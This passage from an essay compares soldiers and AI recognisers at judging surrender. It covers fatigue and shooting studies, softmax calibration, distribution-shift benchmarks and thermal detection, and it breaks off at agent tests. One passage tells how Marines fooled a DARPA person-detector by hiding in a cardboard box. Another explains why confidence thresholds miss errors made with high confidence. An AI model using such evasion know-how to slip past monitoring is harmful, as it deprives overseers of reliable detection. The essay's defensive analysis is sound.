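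Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker, where the outcome is uncertain but good moves reliably improve the odds. This suggests that soldiers can become skilled at tactics. The skill may not extend to recognizing surrender, because Kahneman and Klein also hold that experts are usually skilled at only some of their tasks. An auditor who is good at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud. Similarly, a sergeant may be good at anticipating an ambush but have little skill in telling whether an enemy has stopped firing to surrender or because his rifle jammed.

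Kahneman and Klein do not discuss surrender, but their conditions can be applied to the three events in the field. Recognising the family comes closest to meeting them. Soldiers have recognised families all their lives, and the cues (children, bags, people holding hands) are reliable if the platoon is close enough and has enough light to see them. Deciding whether to keep attacking the squad while the family is nearby fits the conditions less well. It requires an estimate of harm that the commander may never be able to check, since he rarely learns what would have happened had he waited.

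Soldiers get poor feedback on their judgments of whether a man who drops his rifle is surrendering. Hands and posture are fairly good cues, and soldiers practise taking prisoners, but the role players surrender in ways that an instructor has chosen. In combat, a soldier who holds his fire soon finds out whether the man was giving up, but one who shoots usually never does and can go on believing that he was right. Kahneman and Klein describe similarly misleading feedback in the case of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them and made his predictions appear correct.

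The case of the man lying in the grass meets neither condition. If he is pretending, he is trying to hide every cue that would give him away. If the soldier shoots him, he will lie still whether he was wounded or pretending, although a search of the body may turn up a hidden weapon. A soldier who feels sure whether such a man is pretending is probably relying on something other than skill.

Feeling certain doesn't help a soldier tell a skilled intuition from a bad one. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people have no inner sign that separates the two, and that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, whatever its quality. An intelligence report of an armed man, a radio message repeating that report and a glimpse of something dark in his hand can make a soldier certain because they agree, although the radio message adds no new evidence. As a young psychologist in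 the Israeli army, Kahneman helped choose candidates for officer training. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how the man would do in combat. The training school's statistics showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he felt just as certain about the next candidate.

Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared experts with simple statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in eight, mainly because a formula treats the same facts the same way every time. That consistency might also beat intuition on the battlefield when cues are weak, as they are with the man in the grass. But building such a formula takes a collection of similar cases, a reliable record of how each turned out, and conditions that are unlikely to change. Surrenders provide few similar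 cases and few reliable records of outcomes, and an enemy who learns how the formula works can change the conditions on purpose. Kahneman and Klein also want people to supervise any algorithm that replaces judgment, but they warn that supervisors become less watchful when an algorithm is in charge.

### Exhausted cadets and an order that no longer fits

Without deceiving soldiers, it is hard to test whether they will stop when an order has gone wrong. Larsen deceived Norwegian cadets in an experiment published in 2001. The cadets, who were badly short of sleep, were ordered to fire on a range where they expected to find dummies. People had taken the dummies' places, and the organisers had secretly made the weapons harmless. Many of the cadets fired anyway.

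This is the nearest any experiment has come to the situation of the platoon at the tree line. The order was reasonable when the cadets first heard it, the facts changed, and only the person holding the rifle could respond. The result counts against the view that soldiers can be relied on to notice such changes. But adaptive judgment requires both recognising a change and acting on it, and the experiment doesn't show which of these the cadets failed to do. A cadet may fire because he doesn't see that the dummies represent people. He may also see it and obey anyway, as most of the volunteers did in Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, when an experimenter told them to give another person electric shocks. Asking the cadets afterwards settles only part of this, since people are often wrong about why they did something.

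Obeying also makes more sense on a training range than on a battlefield. Cadets have good reason to believe that their instructors would not let them kill anyone, and a cadet who sees a figure move may conclude that somebody else has already considered the danger. A soldier in combat has less reason to assume this, although he too may trust that his commander knows something he doesn't. Because the cadets were all exhausted, the experiment doesn't show how many rested ones would have fired. It is also difficult to repeat, since cadets who have heard that instructors run such tests will look for the trick.

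Olsen, Pallesen and Espevik (2013), in *The impact of partial sleep deprivation on military naval officers’ ability*, compared tired people with rested people, though on a different task. They tested 62 first-year cadets at the Royal Norwegian Naval Academy in linked ship simulators twice, a week apart, once rested and once after five days of sleeping about two and a half hours a day. Half of the cadets did the rested exercise first, so that practice would not distort the result. After the briefing and planning, just before the operation began, each cadet had ten minutes to write down every tactical and moral problem that might come up. A typical moral problem was how to limit civilian casualties from the ships' artillery. Three raters who didn't know which cadets were tired scored the answers.

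Rested cadets named 2.96 moral problems on average and tired ones 2.02, a fall of about a third. Tactical problems fell from 4.70 to 3.51, about a quarter. The problems that tired cadets did list were, on average, not significantly less likely or less serious than those they listed when rested. Olsen and colleagues suspect that training had drilled the obvious problems into them so thoroughly that they came to mind without effort. If so, fatigue mainly removed the less obvious problems, which matters here because unforeseen situations are by definition not among the problems everybody has learned. The study shows that tired cadets expect less trouble. They probably also handle trouble worse when it arrives, but nobody measured that in the simulator, and the study did not cover shooting.

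A Washington State University laboratory study tested how people adapt to an unannounced change. Volunteers learned how to respond to a series of numbers, and then the researchers reversed the rule without telling them. Rested volunteers adapted after 8 to 16 numbers, while sleep-deprived volunteers had hardly adapted after 40, according to the university's *Breakthrough study links sleep loss, decision disasters*. Psychologist Paul Whitney, one of the researchers, said earlier laboratory tests had found only small effects of sleep loss on decisions, which was hard to reconcile with the disasters that tired people cause outside the laboratory. Those tests had mostly left out the change. The volunteers were in no danger, so the study is weak evidence of how a frightened soldier would perform, but it isolates the ability to adapt to a change, which a soldier needs when someone drops a rifle.

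Harrison (2000) reviewed research on sleep loss and decisions and found that tired people cope fairly well with tasks that follow known rules but badly with surprises and with revising a plan. In one of the studies she reviewed, sleep-deprived doctors could still follow long, complicated articles from a surgical journal. At the University of Texas, Todd Maddox and David Schnyer tested 49 US Army cadets from West Point on quick sorting tasks. Moderate sleep loss pushed some of them away from fast, accurate judgment by pattern and towards working through explicit rules (UT News, *Sleep Deprivation Negatively Affects Split-Second Decision Making, Study Shows*, 2009). Klein's firefighters relied on fast pattern judgment. A soldier who has lost it and also struggles to revise his plan behaves rather like a fixed program, except that he may also forget one of the conditions.

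When researchers followed units through exercises at the US Army's National Training Center, soldiers in squads and vehicle crews averaged seven to eight hours of sleep a night, while officers at battalion and brigade level averaged little more than four. The junior soldiers performed better as the exercise went on, and the senior officers performed worse. If this also happens in war, riflemen may be better able to notice that an order no longer fits the situation than the officers who can withdraw it.

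### Staged shootings

*Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing upon an unarmed person* describes a close-combat test in which 24 trainees carried weapons loaded with non-lethal training ammunition. Each trainee met three role players: an armed attacker, an unarmed person behaving aggressively, and an unarmed person behaving passively. All 24 shot the attacker. Six also shot the unarmed aggressive person, and two shot the passive one. One trainee shot both, so seven of the 24 shot at least one unarmed person.

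The organisers had told the unarmed role players to obey any command, so a participant in doubt could have shouted "show me your hands" and seen that they were empty. Soldiers can create cues as well as look for them, and practice at doing so may matter as much as sharper eyes. The figures are rough, since six errors among 24 people are compatible with a true error rate of anywhere from about a tenth to nearly a half. The participants also took this test before their training, so it shows only the skills they brought to the course.

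In 2012, Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues in the Netherlands had police officers face video suspects who appeared suddenly and either fired a gun or surrendered without one. In half of the test, a cannon beside the screen could shoot small plastic bullets at the officers, who became anxious and shot surrendering suspects more often than when it was off. Their eyes moved in much the same way in both conditions, and the researchers concluded that anxious officers saw the same things as calm ones but acted more on what they expected to see. This matters for surrender because anxiety tilted the officers' doubtful decisions towards shooting, rather than only making them clumsier. Plastic bullets sting but don't kill, so real fire could have a larger or different effect.

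William Helton and colleagues studied habit instead of fear. They treated some friendly-fire accidents as failures to stop a movement that has become automatic. Small groups of participants with infrared guns moved through a building and met research assistants who played friends or enemies. Participants shot more friends when most of the people they met were enemies. Similarly, a soldier who has fired at twenty armed men in a row may already be pulling the trigger when the twenty-first puts his hands up. The mechanism implies that a rare event such as surrender is dangerous because it is rare, even when the soldier knows the rules and can see clearly.

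The same risk grows with mental fatigue. *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance* reports on a test in which twenty American infantry soldiers fired live ammunition on an outdoor range after mentally tiring work. Fatigue impaired their decisions about which targets to shoot. All had qualified with a rifle within the past year, so training in hitting a target evidently does not prevent this. Debbie S. Ma of California State University and her colleagues found more racial bias in decisions to shoot among tired students in an experiment and among tired police recruits in a second study. The recruits had not been assigned to lose sleep, so some other difference between the tired and the rested ones could explain part of the second result.

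In a 2015 study, Adam Biggs and colleagues gave volunteers several sessions of computer exercises in withholding a response, while a comparison group practised searching for objects on a screen. The first group then shot fewer civilians in a simulated shooting task, which suggests that restraint is partly a skill that armies can train. The volunteers were not soldiers, though, and a gain in a simulator shortly after training may fade over a six-month deployment. According to *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, training police cadets in where to look and what to attend to also improved their decisions in scenarios with live ammunition.

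Results from those police scenarios also don't carry over easily to a field with a man lying in the grass, because the scenarios include only clear cases. A filmed suspect talks on the phone for about thirteen seconds, then draws either a silver pistol or a red passport and points it at the camera. The researchers worked with police trainers to make shooting at the pistol clearly right and shooting at the passport clearly wrong, so that they could score the answers. Such a test measures speed, attention and self-control, but it leaves out the cases where a careful, well-rested soldier would still not know what to do, which are the cases Sparrow and Heller disagree about.

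Other studies with realistic settings measure something other than the decision to shoot. In *Effects of Coping-Related Traits and Psychophysiological Stress Responses*, police recruits walked down a hallway, found a target person in the last room and fired six shots, first in a calm scenario and then in a stressful one. They always had to shoot, so the study shows how stress affects aim but not whether it affects restraint. Because the calm scenario always came first, the effects of stress also can't be separated from those of practice and tiredness. *Effects of overnight military training and acute battle stress* put 45 Finnish conscripts through a close-quarters battle exercise, some after a night of training without normal sleep, and tested their self-control before and after with a computer task in which a slip meant pressing the wrong key. In a 2025 pilot study, *Cognitive Flexibility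 Predicts Live-Fire Rifle Marksmanship in Airborne Cadets*, twenty Polish cadets fired forty rounds at human silhouettes between 50 and 300 metres away and earned a point for each hit. Cadets with more flexible minds hit more silhouettes, but they were supposed to shoot at all of them.

Samples of about twenty people can't show much about individual differences, which seem to be large. Seventeen of the 24 trainees shot nobody unarmed. *Military tactical adaptive decision making during simulated military operational stress* (2023) links how well people adapt their tactics under stress to their personality, resilience and aerobic fitness. If that is right, asking whether "the trained soldier" adapts better than a machine is a little misleading, because an army sends out both soldiers who adapt well and soldiers who adapt badly, and it rarely knows which are which.

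### What soldiers say about civilians

Surveys can reach people who have been in combat, which simulators cannot reproduce. The best known are by the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team, which questioned soldiers and Marines in Iraq. In its 2006 survey, fewer than half of the soldiers, and a smaller share of the Marines, agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect. About a tenth said that they had mistreated non-combatants or damaged property unnecessarily. People tend to underreport such conduct even on anonymous forms, so the true share is probably higher. These results give reason to doubt the idealised human whom Heller accuses the critics of imagining. But a soldier's attitude towards civilians does not determine whether he shoots. A soldier who resents the people around him may still hold his fire because the rules of engagement demand it or his sergeant is watching, and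 one who thinks well of them may shoot a driver who fails to stop.

*Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not* describes a questionnaire experiment with 157 Israeli soldiers and officers, most of whom a research assistant approached on the train to their bases. Some were randomly assigned to write a short passage about military debriefings, to remind them that they might have to answer for their decisions, and the others wrote about exercise. All of them then said what emotions they expected to feel and decided what to do in eight scenarios involving enemy civilian casualties. Random assignment makes this a fair test of whether accountability affects what soldiers say they would accept. The participants' average age was twenty, and they had time to think and were not under fire.

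In the American survey, more than a quarter of the soldiers and Marines said they had faced ethical situations in Iraq in which they did not know how to respond. Supporters of autonomous weapons can cite this as evidence that training leaves large gaps, though a soldier who knows he is unsure can wait, shout a warning or call his sergeant, which is a human form of abstention. The figure leaves out the more worrying soldiers, those who were sure but wrong, because they would have answered that they had never had the problem.

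## Tests of image-recognition systems on conditions they were not trained for

An image recogniser attaches a confidence score to each label, so researchers can compare its confidence with the truth, whereas a soldier who is sure and wrong usually leaves no record of how sure he was. Researchers can also show the recogniser thousands of pictures unlike its training data and count the errors, which they cannot do with riflemen under fire. Most of the test pictures show everyday objects, vehicles or drones, so the results are only indirectly relevant to surrender. They are more directly relevant to the recognisers that armies have already put into weapons, some of which have killed people.

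### From a picture to a percentage

The recogniser receives a picture as a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel, and puts them through many layers of multiplication and addition. The early layers usually respond to simple features such as edges, and the later ones to combinations that may correspond to a wheel or a helmet. The last layer gives each class on the developers' list a score, which can be any number, positive or negative. During training, a program adjusts the multipliers a little at a time so that each labelled picture produces a higher score for its own class.

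The recogniser then converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. For each class, it raises e (about 2.718) to the power of its score and divides the result by the sum of the results for all the classes. The probabilities therefore add up to one.

In an invented example, a recogniser with three classes gives a picture a score of 4 for "armed fighter", 1 for "civilian" and 0 for "vehicle". Raising e to the power of each score gives 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each result by that sum gives 94 per cent for "armed fighter", 5 per cent for "civilian" and 2 per cent for "vehicle", which total 101 because of rounding.

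An image classifier with three labels, one of them "armed fighter", can give that label a score of 94 per cent for a man who is surrendering, kneeling at a tree line beside the rifle he has dropped. The three scores add up to 100 per cent and "surrendering" is not one of the labels, so the 94 per cent only compares "armed fighter" with the other two.

The formula's result depends only on the differences between the scores, so scores of −6, −9 and −10 produce the same 94, 5 and 2 per cent as scores of 4, 1 and 0. Low scores for every class may be a sign that the picture looks like nothing in the training data, but the percentages don't show whether the scores were low. Adding a "none of these" class is of limited help, because developers have to choose training pictures for it and can't collect pictures of cases they failed to think of.

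If a recogniser's percentages are too high, developers can divide all its scores by the same number before applying the formula. Dividing by two turns 4, 1 and 0 into 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 74, 16 and 10 per cent. Developers choose the number that makes stated confidence match accuracy on a set of test pictures. The correction never changes which label comes first, so the system still labels the kneeling man an armed fighter. It also works only for pictures like those in the test set.

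### What an average leaves out

Suppose a hypothetical recogniser is right on 96 per cent of familiar pictures and 25 per cent of novel ones. If 2 per cent of the test pictures are novel, its overall accuracy is 94.6 per cent, so an army buying the system would see a score only slightly below the one for familiar pictures alone. In war, the share of novel pictures depends partly on the weather and the enemy, and if it rose to half, the same system's accuracy would fall to 60.5 per cent.

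Averages can hide bad calibration in the same way. If this recogniser reported 95 per cent confidence for every picture, its confidence would be within half a percentage point of its accuracy in the first test, and it would appear well calibrated. On the novel pictures, its confidence would be 70 points too high. Testers would discover this only if they anticipated such pictures and scored them separately.

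Academic researchers have built several test sets to measure how well image-recognition systems handle conditions they were not trained for. In the 2010s the standard test was ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs from the web. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a second test set, ImageNet-V2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, although they had not tried to make the pictures harder. For ObjectNet, also from 2019, Andrei Barbu and colleagues deliberately made the pictures harder by paying people to photograph objects in their own homes at odd angles and against unexpected backgrounds, and accuracy fell by 40 to 45 points. WILDS, published by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues in 2021, tests systems on changes that occur in practice, such as wildlife cameras in new places, tissue samples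 from a different hospital and satellite pictures from later years.

Such tests go out of date as training data grows. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about ImageNet-C, a 2019 test that added blur, noise and bad weather to ImageNet pictures. Developers now train large models on hundreds of millions or billions of web pictures, many of which are already blurred or noisy. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean that a model has seen such pictures before, and is weak evidence of how it will handle something new.

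Li and colleagues made six artificial distortions that rarely appear on the web. One pastes stickers over the object, and another rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures. A large model sorted clean pictures into 16 broad categories with 99.8 per cent accuracy, but its accuracy was only 24.6 per cent with the stickers and 45.2 per cent with the mosaic. Further training on the same distortions raised these figures to 67.4 and 80.6 per cent. The distorted pictures therefore contained enough information to recognise many more of the objects, but the model had not at first learned to use it.

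### Shortcuts and military tests

Such drops happen partly because recognisers learn shortcuts, features that accompany the right answer in the training pictures but not elsewhere. If every tank in the training data stands in a field and every lorry on a road, the recogniser can score well by telling fields from roads. It will then misidentify a lorry in a field as a tank. A recogniser trained only on side views of a missile can similarly rely on an outline that is not visible from directly above. Training does not discourage a shortcut that always gives the right answer on the training pictures, and a test on more pictures from the same source will not reveal it.

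Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* describes how US Marines evaded a system that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing to warn squads of approaching people. For six days, Marines walked around in front of the system to supply training data. On the seventh, eight of them tried to reach the sensor and touch it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The system detected none of the eight. Task & Purpose retells the story in *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*.

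The system had learned what people look like when they walk. A child would have spotted the box, because it was moving and, according to the DARPA official who told Scharre the story, giggling could be heard from it. But the Marines were trying to beat the system and had watched it for a week, as an enemy might. Scharre cautioned that the test did not show what such systems could do by 2023, and six days of data from one squad is very little by current standards. His more lasting point is that an enemy will keep finding new things to do.

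The kneeling man was mislabeled, but here the system detected nobody, so an operator sees no low confidence score to make him suspicious. Whether this is dangerous depends on how the system is used. A gun that fires at whatever it detects would not fire at a soldier crawling forward to surrender if its training data held only walking men. A commander who relies on the same detector to check a kill zone for civilians could conclude that the zone is empty when a wounded woman is lying in it.

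A US Air Force test of an experimental targeting program produced the opposite failure. The program was "confidently wrong", Major General Daniel Simpson said in December 2021, in remarks reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. It first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at a slant. When testers gave it data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above, its accuracy fell to about 25 per cent, while it reported 90 per cent confidence. Simpson blamed the training data.

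Later accounts changed some details. Defense One says that the target was a surface-to-surface missile, whereas HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* says surface-to-air. Defense One mentions surface-to-air missiles only later, as an example of something hard to photograph, which probably explains the mix-up. Air Force Times wrote in 2026 that the program had scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test in which the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed. He did not say how many pictures the testers used or which of the three changes lowered the score. Because his figures are a general's summary of one experiment, they do not establish a typical error rate for military recognisers.

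The best-known comparison with people concerns Project Maven, a Pentagon system that has searched satellite and drone imagery for objects of military interest since 2017. People review its output and authorise any response. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and that its accuracy dropped to 30 per cent or lower in snow. The analysts' figure is not for snow, where people also struggle to see a white-painted vehicle, so the report does not show how far the gap widened. Developers have also had two years since then to retrain the system. Even so, snow is foreseeable, and Maven had been running for about seven years when Bloomberg published the figures.

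### Heat cameras and drones

Drones often carry thermal cameras, which record heat and so work at night. Developers have far fewer labelled thermal pictures than ordinary photographs. *Unlocking Thermal Aerial Imaging* (2025) reports that models trained on visible-light pictures perform worse on thermal ones. Two studies from 2026 measure how performance changes when models move from one set of thermal pictures to another.

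Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation with many defence projects, trained a detector to find vehicles in thermal pictures taken mostly from 40 to 120 metres up (*RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, 2026). They used a standard score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding every vehicle, avoiding false alarms and placing the box around each one accurately. The detector scored 63.3 on new pictures from the same sources, 50.8 on a similar-looking collection not used in training, and 25.6 on pictures taken from only 5 to 20 metres up, where vehicles look bigger and appear from a different angle.

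The last drop was partly due to harder pictures. Even after the researchers added real thermal pictures from the low-flying collection to the training data, the detector scored only 52.3 on that collection. Unfamiliarity therefore accounted for about 27 points of the drop.

Eker and colleagues tried to recover those points without any thermal pictures from the new setting. They used image-generating software to turn ordinary colour photographs of it into artificial thermal ones. Adding these to the training data, together with plain grey copies of the photographs, raised the low-altitude score to as much as 41.6, closing about three-fifths of the gap to the result with real thermal data. The best combination for the similar collection reached 62.4, against 67.5 with real data. The grey copies alone produced much of the gain, so the detector had lacked examples of the scenery and the angle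 as well as of the heat. One of the generating methods made the results worse because it moved vehicles within the picture, so the labels marked empty road.

Retraining helps a detector handle changes in conditions that an army can anticipate. A unit that expects to fight in a certain valley, for example, can photograph it beforehand and retrain its detector. Retraining does not help with situations that nobody photographed, such as a man kneeling beside his rifle.

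In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), Lenhard, Kels and Koch of the German Aerospace Center tested models that detect drones in thermal images. They trained a separate model on each of several public image collections and tested it on all the others. The model trained on the largest collection missed 54 per cent of the drones in new images from that collection, and 99.9 per cent in a collection filmed from another drone and stored in false colours instead of grey. The researchers counted every detection to which the model gave more than 25 per cent confidence, so a cautious setting does not explain these misses.

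Two of the test collections showed the same drone flights at the same places, filmed with different cameras. A model trained on the sharper camera's pictures scored 61.4 points on the other camera's pictures, almost as high as the 62.5 scored by a model trained on those pictures. In the opposite direction, the score fell from 69.0 to 45.9. A change of camera alone can therefore reduce a detector's score by a third. Some models did better on an unfamiliar collection than models trained on it, apparently because their own training data was more varied.

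Lenhard and colleagues also examined individual errors. The camera had printed text such as temperature scales onto some recordings, and the detector sometimes mistook a printed character for a drone, a clear example of a shortcut. It also mistook aircraft for drones while missing the real drone in the same picture. In one sequence, the detector lost a drone after the camera automatically adjusted its contrast, although the drone remained visible in the following frames. The detector missed 12 per cent of the drones over water and 68 per cent of those in urban areas. When a drone was about as warm as its background, the miss rate rose from 38 to 65 per cent.

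The choice of training data affected scores more than the choice of model. Seven models trained on the same pictures scored between 64.8 and 75.9, while a single model scored between 13.1 and 74.7 depending on its training pictures. All seven belong to the YOLO family, fast detectors small enough for cheap equipment, and the largest general-purpose models might do better. However, a small drone that loses its radio link has to run its detector on board, so it is more likely to carry something like YOLO. These results do not show how well such detectors find people, who are warmer than plastic drones and usually closer to the camera.

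### When a recogniser should decline to answer

The simplest form of abstention is to pass a picture to a person when the highest probability the recogniser assigns to any label falls below a threshold, say 90 per cent. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) gives two conditions for this to work. Raising the threshold has to steadily lower the error rate among the remaining answers, and confidence has to fall when the evidence gets worse, for example when a video has a lower resolution.

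In the invented example, the kneeling man's label passes a threshold of 90 per cent because its confidence is 94. A threshold of 95 would reject it, along with the label of every actual fighter who scored 94, and the operator might soon have more pictures to check than he could look at. Simpson gave no breakdown for the Air Force program, but if each of its answers had a confidence of about 90 per cent, a threshold of 85 would have accepted them all and one of 95 would have rejected them all, including the quarter that were right. A threshold catches only errors made with low confidence, so it misses silent failures. For the same reason, Sparrow rejected weapons that request permission only when uncertain.

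Developers can add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. One type uses the scores before softmax, because softmax turns 4, 1 and 0 into the same probabilities as −6, −9 and −10. Another compares the recogniser's internal values for a new picture with those for the training pictures, and raises an alarm if the new picture is too far from all of them. A third approach runs several separately trained recognisers and treats disagreement among them as a warning.

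These methods detect some unfamiliar pictures but are not yet reliable. In *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a committee of the US National Academies told the Air Force that models "cannot robustly detect" data from outside their training distribution. It noted that shifts in the data often come gradually, as dirt builds up on a sensor or the landscape in satellite pictures changes, and that even an update to a sensor's software can cause one. For attacks in which an enemy has tampered with the training data, the committee recommended monitors to track the system's performance during use. Testers would make the system fail on purpose to check whether the monitor detects it.

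Detectors of unfamiliar inputs may also miss the kneeling man, for a more basic reason. Soldiers kneel to shoot, so the training data for "armed fighter" probably contains many kneeling men with rifles near their hands, and his picture may look entirely familiar. His intention and legal status have changed, but these detectors measure only how strange a picture looks. The casualty in the foil blanket would be much easier to detect.

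Vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words, might in principle do better, since an operator can ask whether a man is surrendering even if the model has no predefined class for surrender. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of these models, warns that their performance may drop sharply with unusual lighting or viewpoints, and that slightly rewording a question can change the answer. An operator can also ask how sure the model is, but the number it gives needs checking as much as a softmax percentage does.

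*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) measured how closely stated confidence matched accuracy in two fairly small open models. It used expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. Training with a method called VL-Calibration cut the average gap from 43 to 12 points for one model and from 40 to 8 for the other. But on one measure of how much stated confidence depended on the reasoning that led to the answer, the link was close to zero before the training and negative after it. The link was weakest for the part of the reasoning in which the models described what they saw.

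A model can be nearly calibrated on familiar images if it learns how often it is right about a type of question and reports that figure regardless of the image. In fog, its accuracy would fall but its reported confidence would stay the same, even though confidence should fall as the evidence weakens.

*VL-Calibration* (2026), the paper that introduced the training method, also examined the causes of confident mistakes. Its researchers checked 1,000 selected answers by hand and found that most often the model had misperceived a visual detail or invented one. Faulty reasoning from a correct description was less common. They counted any confidence above 40 per cent as high, so many of these mistakes would not pass a strict threshold. The finding still matters for weapons, because a model that invents a rifle could put a false "armed male" into the report that an agent or an officer receives.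 Both studies used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones of 2026, which may be better calibrated. *SIEVES* (2026) argues that deciding when to defer to an expert remains hard even on tests where the accuracy of current models is close to its ceiling.

All these methods end by handing the case to a person, who needs more than the label and the percentage. The person also needs a picture clear enough to show the man's hands, time to look at it and a way to stop the weapon. It helps to know which conditions the training data covered, so that the person can be suspicious of results in other conditions, such as snow. Luke Cropsey, the general responsible for the US Air Force's "battle network" programmes, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* for restricting AI to narrow uses, so that operators keep a good intuition of what the results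 should look like and can second-guess the system. That is hard in an unforeseen situation, where an operator has little idea of what to expect.

The operator's experience can mislead him too. In the invented example where 2 per cent of pictures are novel, he would find about 946 of every 1,000 labels correct, and only some 15 of the errors would come from novel pictures. After a few weeks he would have good reason to trust the system and little practice in noticing the failures that matter most. Kahneman and Klein warn that people who supervise an algorithm become less watchful, which closely fits this situation.

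Air Force Times reports that every Ukrainian drone company its reporters spoke to leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator. An employee of one of them, Aero Center, said this is meant to keep civilians from being hit. That is a company's description of its own product, though, and with last-mile guidance the operator may decide before the final approach begins.

### People and machines looking at the same pictures

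These errors would matter less in the comparison with soldiers if people made as many. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave people and software the same test in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They made pictures from computer models of 51 objects, such as a stretcher and a violin, showing them upright and turned to odd angles. Twenty-four people in Finland, most of them students, and several types of software chose between two names for each picture, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

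People and image recognisers both identified upright objects almost perfectly. When the objects were turned, people with unlimited viewing time still got 98.9 per cent right, while the average score of five leading recognisers fell from 99.6 to 67.1 per cent. The researchers had chosen about half of the turned pictures because another recogniser had failed on them, which biased the test against the machines. On the other half, the recognisers still got only 80 per cent right, and people were again almost perfect.

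People needed time to do this. When the picture vanished after 40 milliseconds and a burst of visual noise followed it, their accuracy on the turned objects fell to 69.8 per cent, close to the machines'. At 150 milliseconds it was 88.4 per cent. People with no time limit took about two seconds on average. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) cites older research in which the time people need grows steadily with the angle of the object, whereas an ordinary recogniser spends the same time on every picture. A soldier with two seconds to look at a crumpled figure therefore has an advantage over such a recogniser, but may have none after only a glimpse between two walls. The plastic-bullet experiment with Dutch police suggests that fear pushes people towards what they expect to see, so a frightened soldier may do worse in two seconds than the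 volunteers, who sat safely at a screen.

Among the vision-language models in the test, Claude 3 Opus got 45.8 per cent of the turned objects right, which is worse than guessing, and GPT-4o got 84.8 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Flash got 97.7 per cent, about as good as people with unlimited time. Ollikka and colleagues could not tell whether Gemini had learned to reconsider the picture in the light of the two names, as people can, or had trained on more suitable data. All these models date from 2024, and developers have replaced them several times since. Gemini's result shows that machines need not be weak at recognising objects from odd angles.

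Machines have caught up further with people on distorted pictures. Li and colleagues showed their stickers, mosaics and other distortions to 19 students in a darkened laboratory, for 2.5 seconds each, and collected 11,400 answers. They compared the best person with the best of 58 models on each distortion. The best model did far better when stickers or geometric shapes covered the object and when the brightness varied in a checkerboard pattern. People and machines did about equally well on the other three distortions, though people beat every model when vertical lines broke up the picture most severely. People had won such comparisons easily a few years earlier.

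Comparing the best models with the best students favours machines in one way that also applies in war, because an army can copy its best model into every drone that has the hardware to run it but cannot give every rifleman the eyesight of its best one. However, the stickers hide objects at random, while an enemy in camouflage hides himself where it most confuses the viewer. Neither the students nor the models were tested on anything like that.

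The type of distortion matters as well as its severity. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an older collection of distorted pictures that both people and models had identified. They ranked 65 kinds and degrees of distortion by how much each one reduced human accuracy, so that difficulty could be compared across types such as blur and low contrast. Models typically did better than people on pictures that people found easy, but people often did better under heavy blur. Only four people judged each condition, so small differences between people and models are unreliable. A long lens in smoke or a drone's vibrating camera produces blur, but a soldier watching the drone's video sees the same blur as the software.

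Machines also make different mistakes from people, even when they make the same number. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people agreed with one another more than with any model about which pictures were hard. In the Finnish study, the recognisers labelled a turned stretcher as a matchstick, probably because of its thin legs, while people who had seen it for 40 milliseconds mostly got it right from its overall shape. The same people mistook a jellyfish for a lampshade, but the recognisers did not.

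*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested four models using pictures generated so that two models would give opposite answers. Sixty people chose between the two labels, and no model matched their answers more often than chance would predict. This is partly a result of the design, since two models that always disagree cannot both match people, which pulls their average towards chance. It is more telling that no model did significantly better than the others, while one person's answer predicted another's about 85 per cent of the time or better.

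The five recognisers in the Finnish test tended to fail on the same rotated objects as the recogniser that the researchers had used to pick the pictures. They scored 54 per cent on the pictures that recogniser got wrong and 80 per cent on those it got right. Two recognisers that agree on "armed fighter" may therefore have made the same mistake. Systems that use disagreement among several recognisers to flag unfamiliar pictures may miss some for the same reason. A person is a better check on a recogniser because he is less likely to fail on the same pictures, but he has to look at the picture before he sees the label, or the label may influence what he sees.

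## Tests of language-model agents in unfamiliar situations

Researchers have to test language-model agents separately, because the confident errors of image recognisers don't show that agents are equally brittle. Unlike an image recogniser, an agent isn't limited to a fixed list of labels, and it can weigh a new event against the purpose of its order.

### Games without instructions

The best-known test of how models handle unfamiliar tasks is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few possible moves, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to try things, watch what changes, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. Later levels build on the rules of earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers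 and familiar symbols so that models could not rely on what they had read. People who had never seen the games solved all of them.

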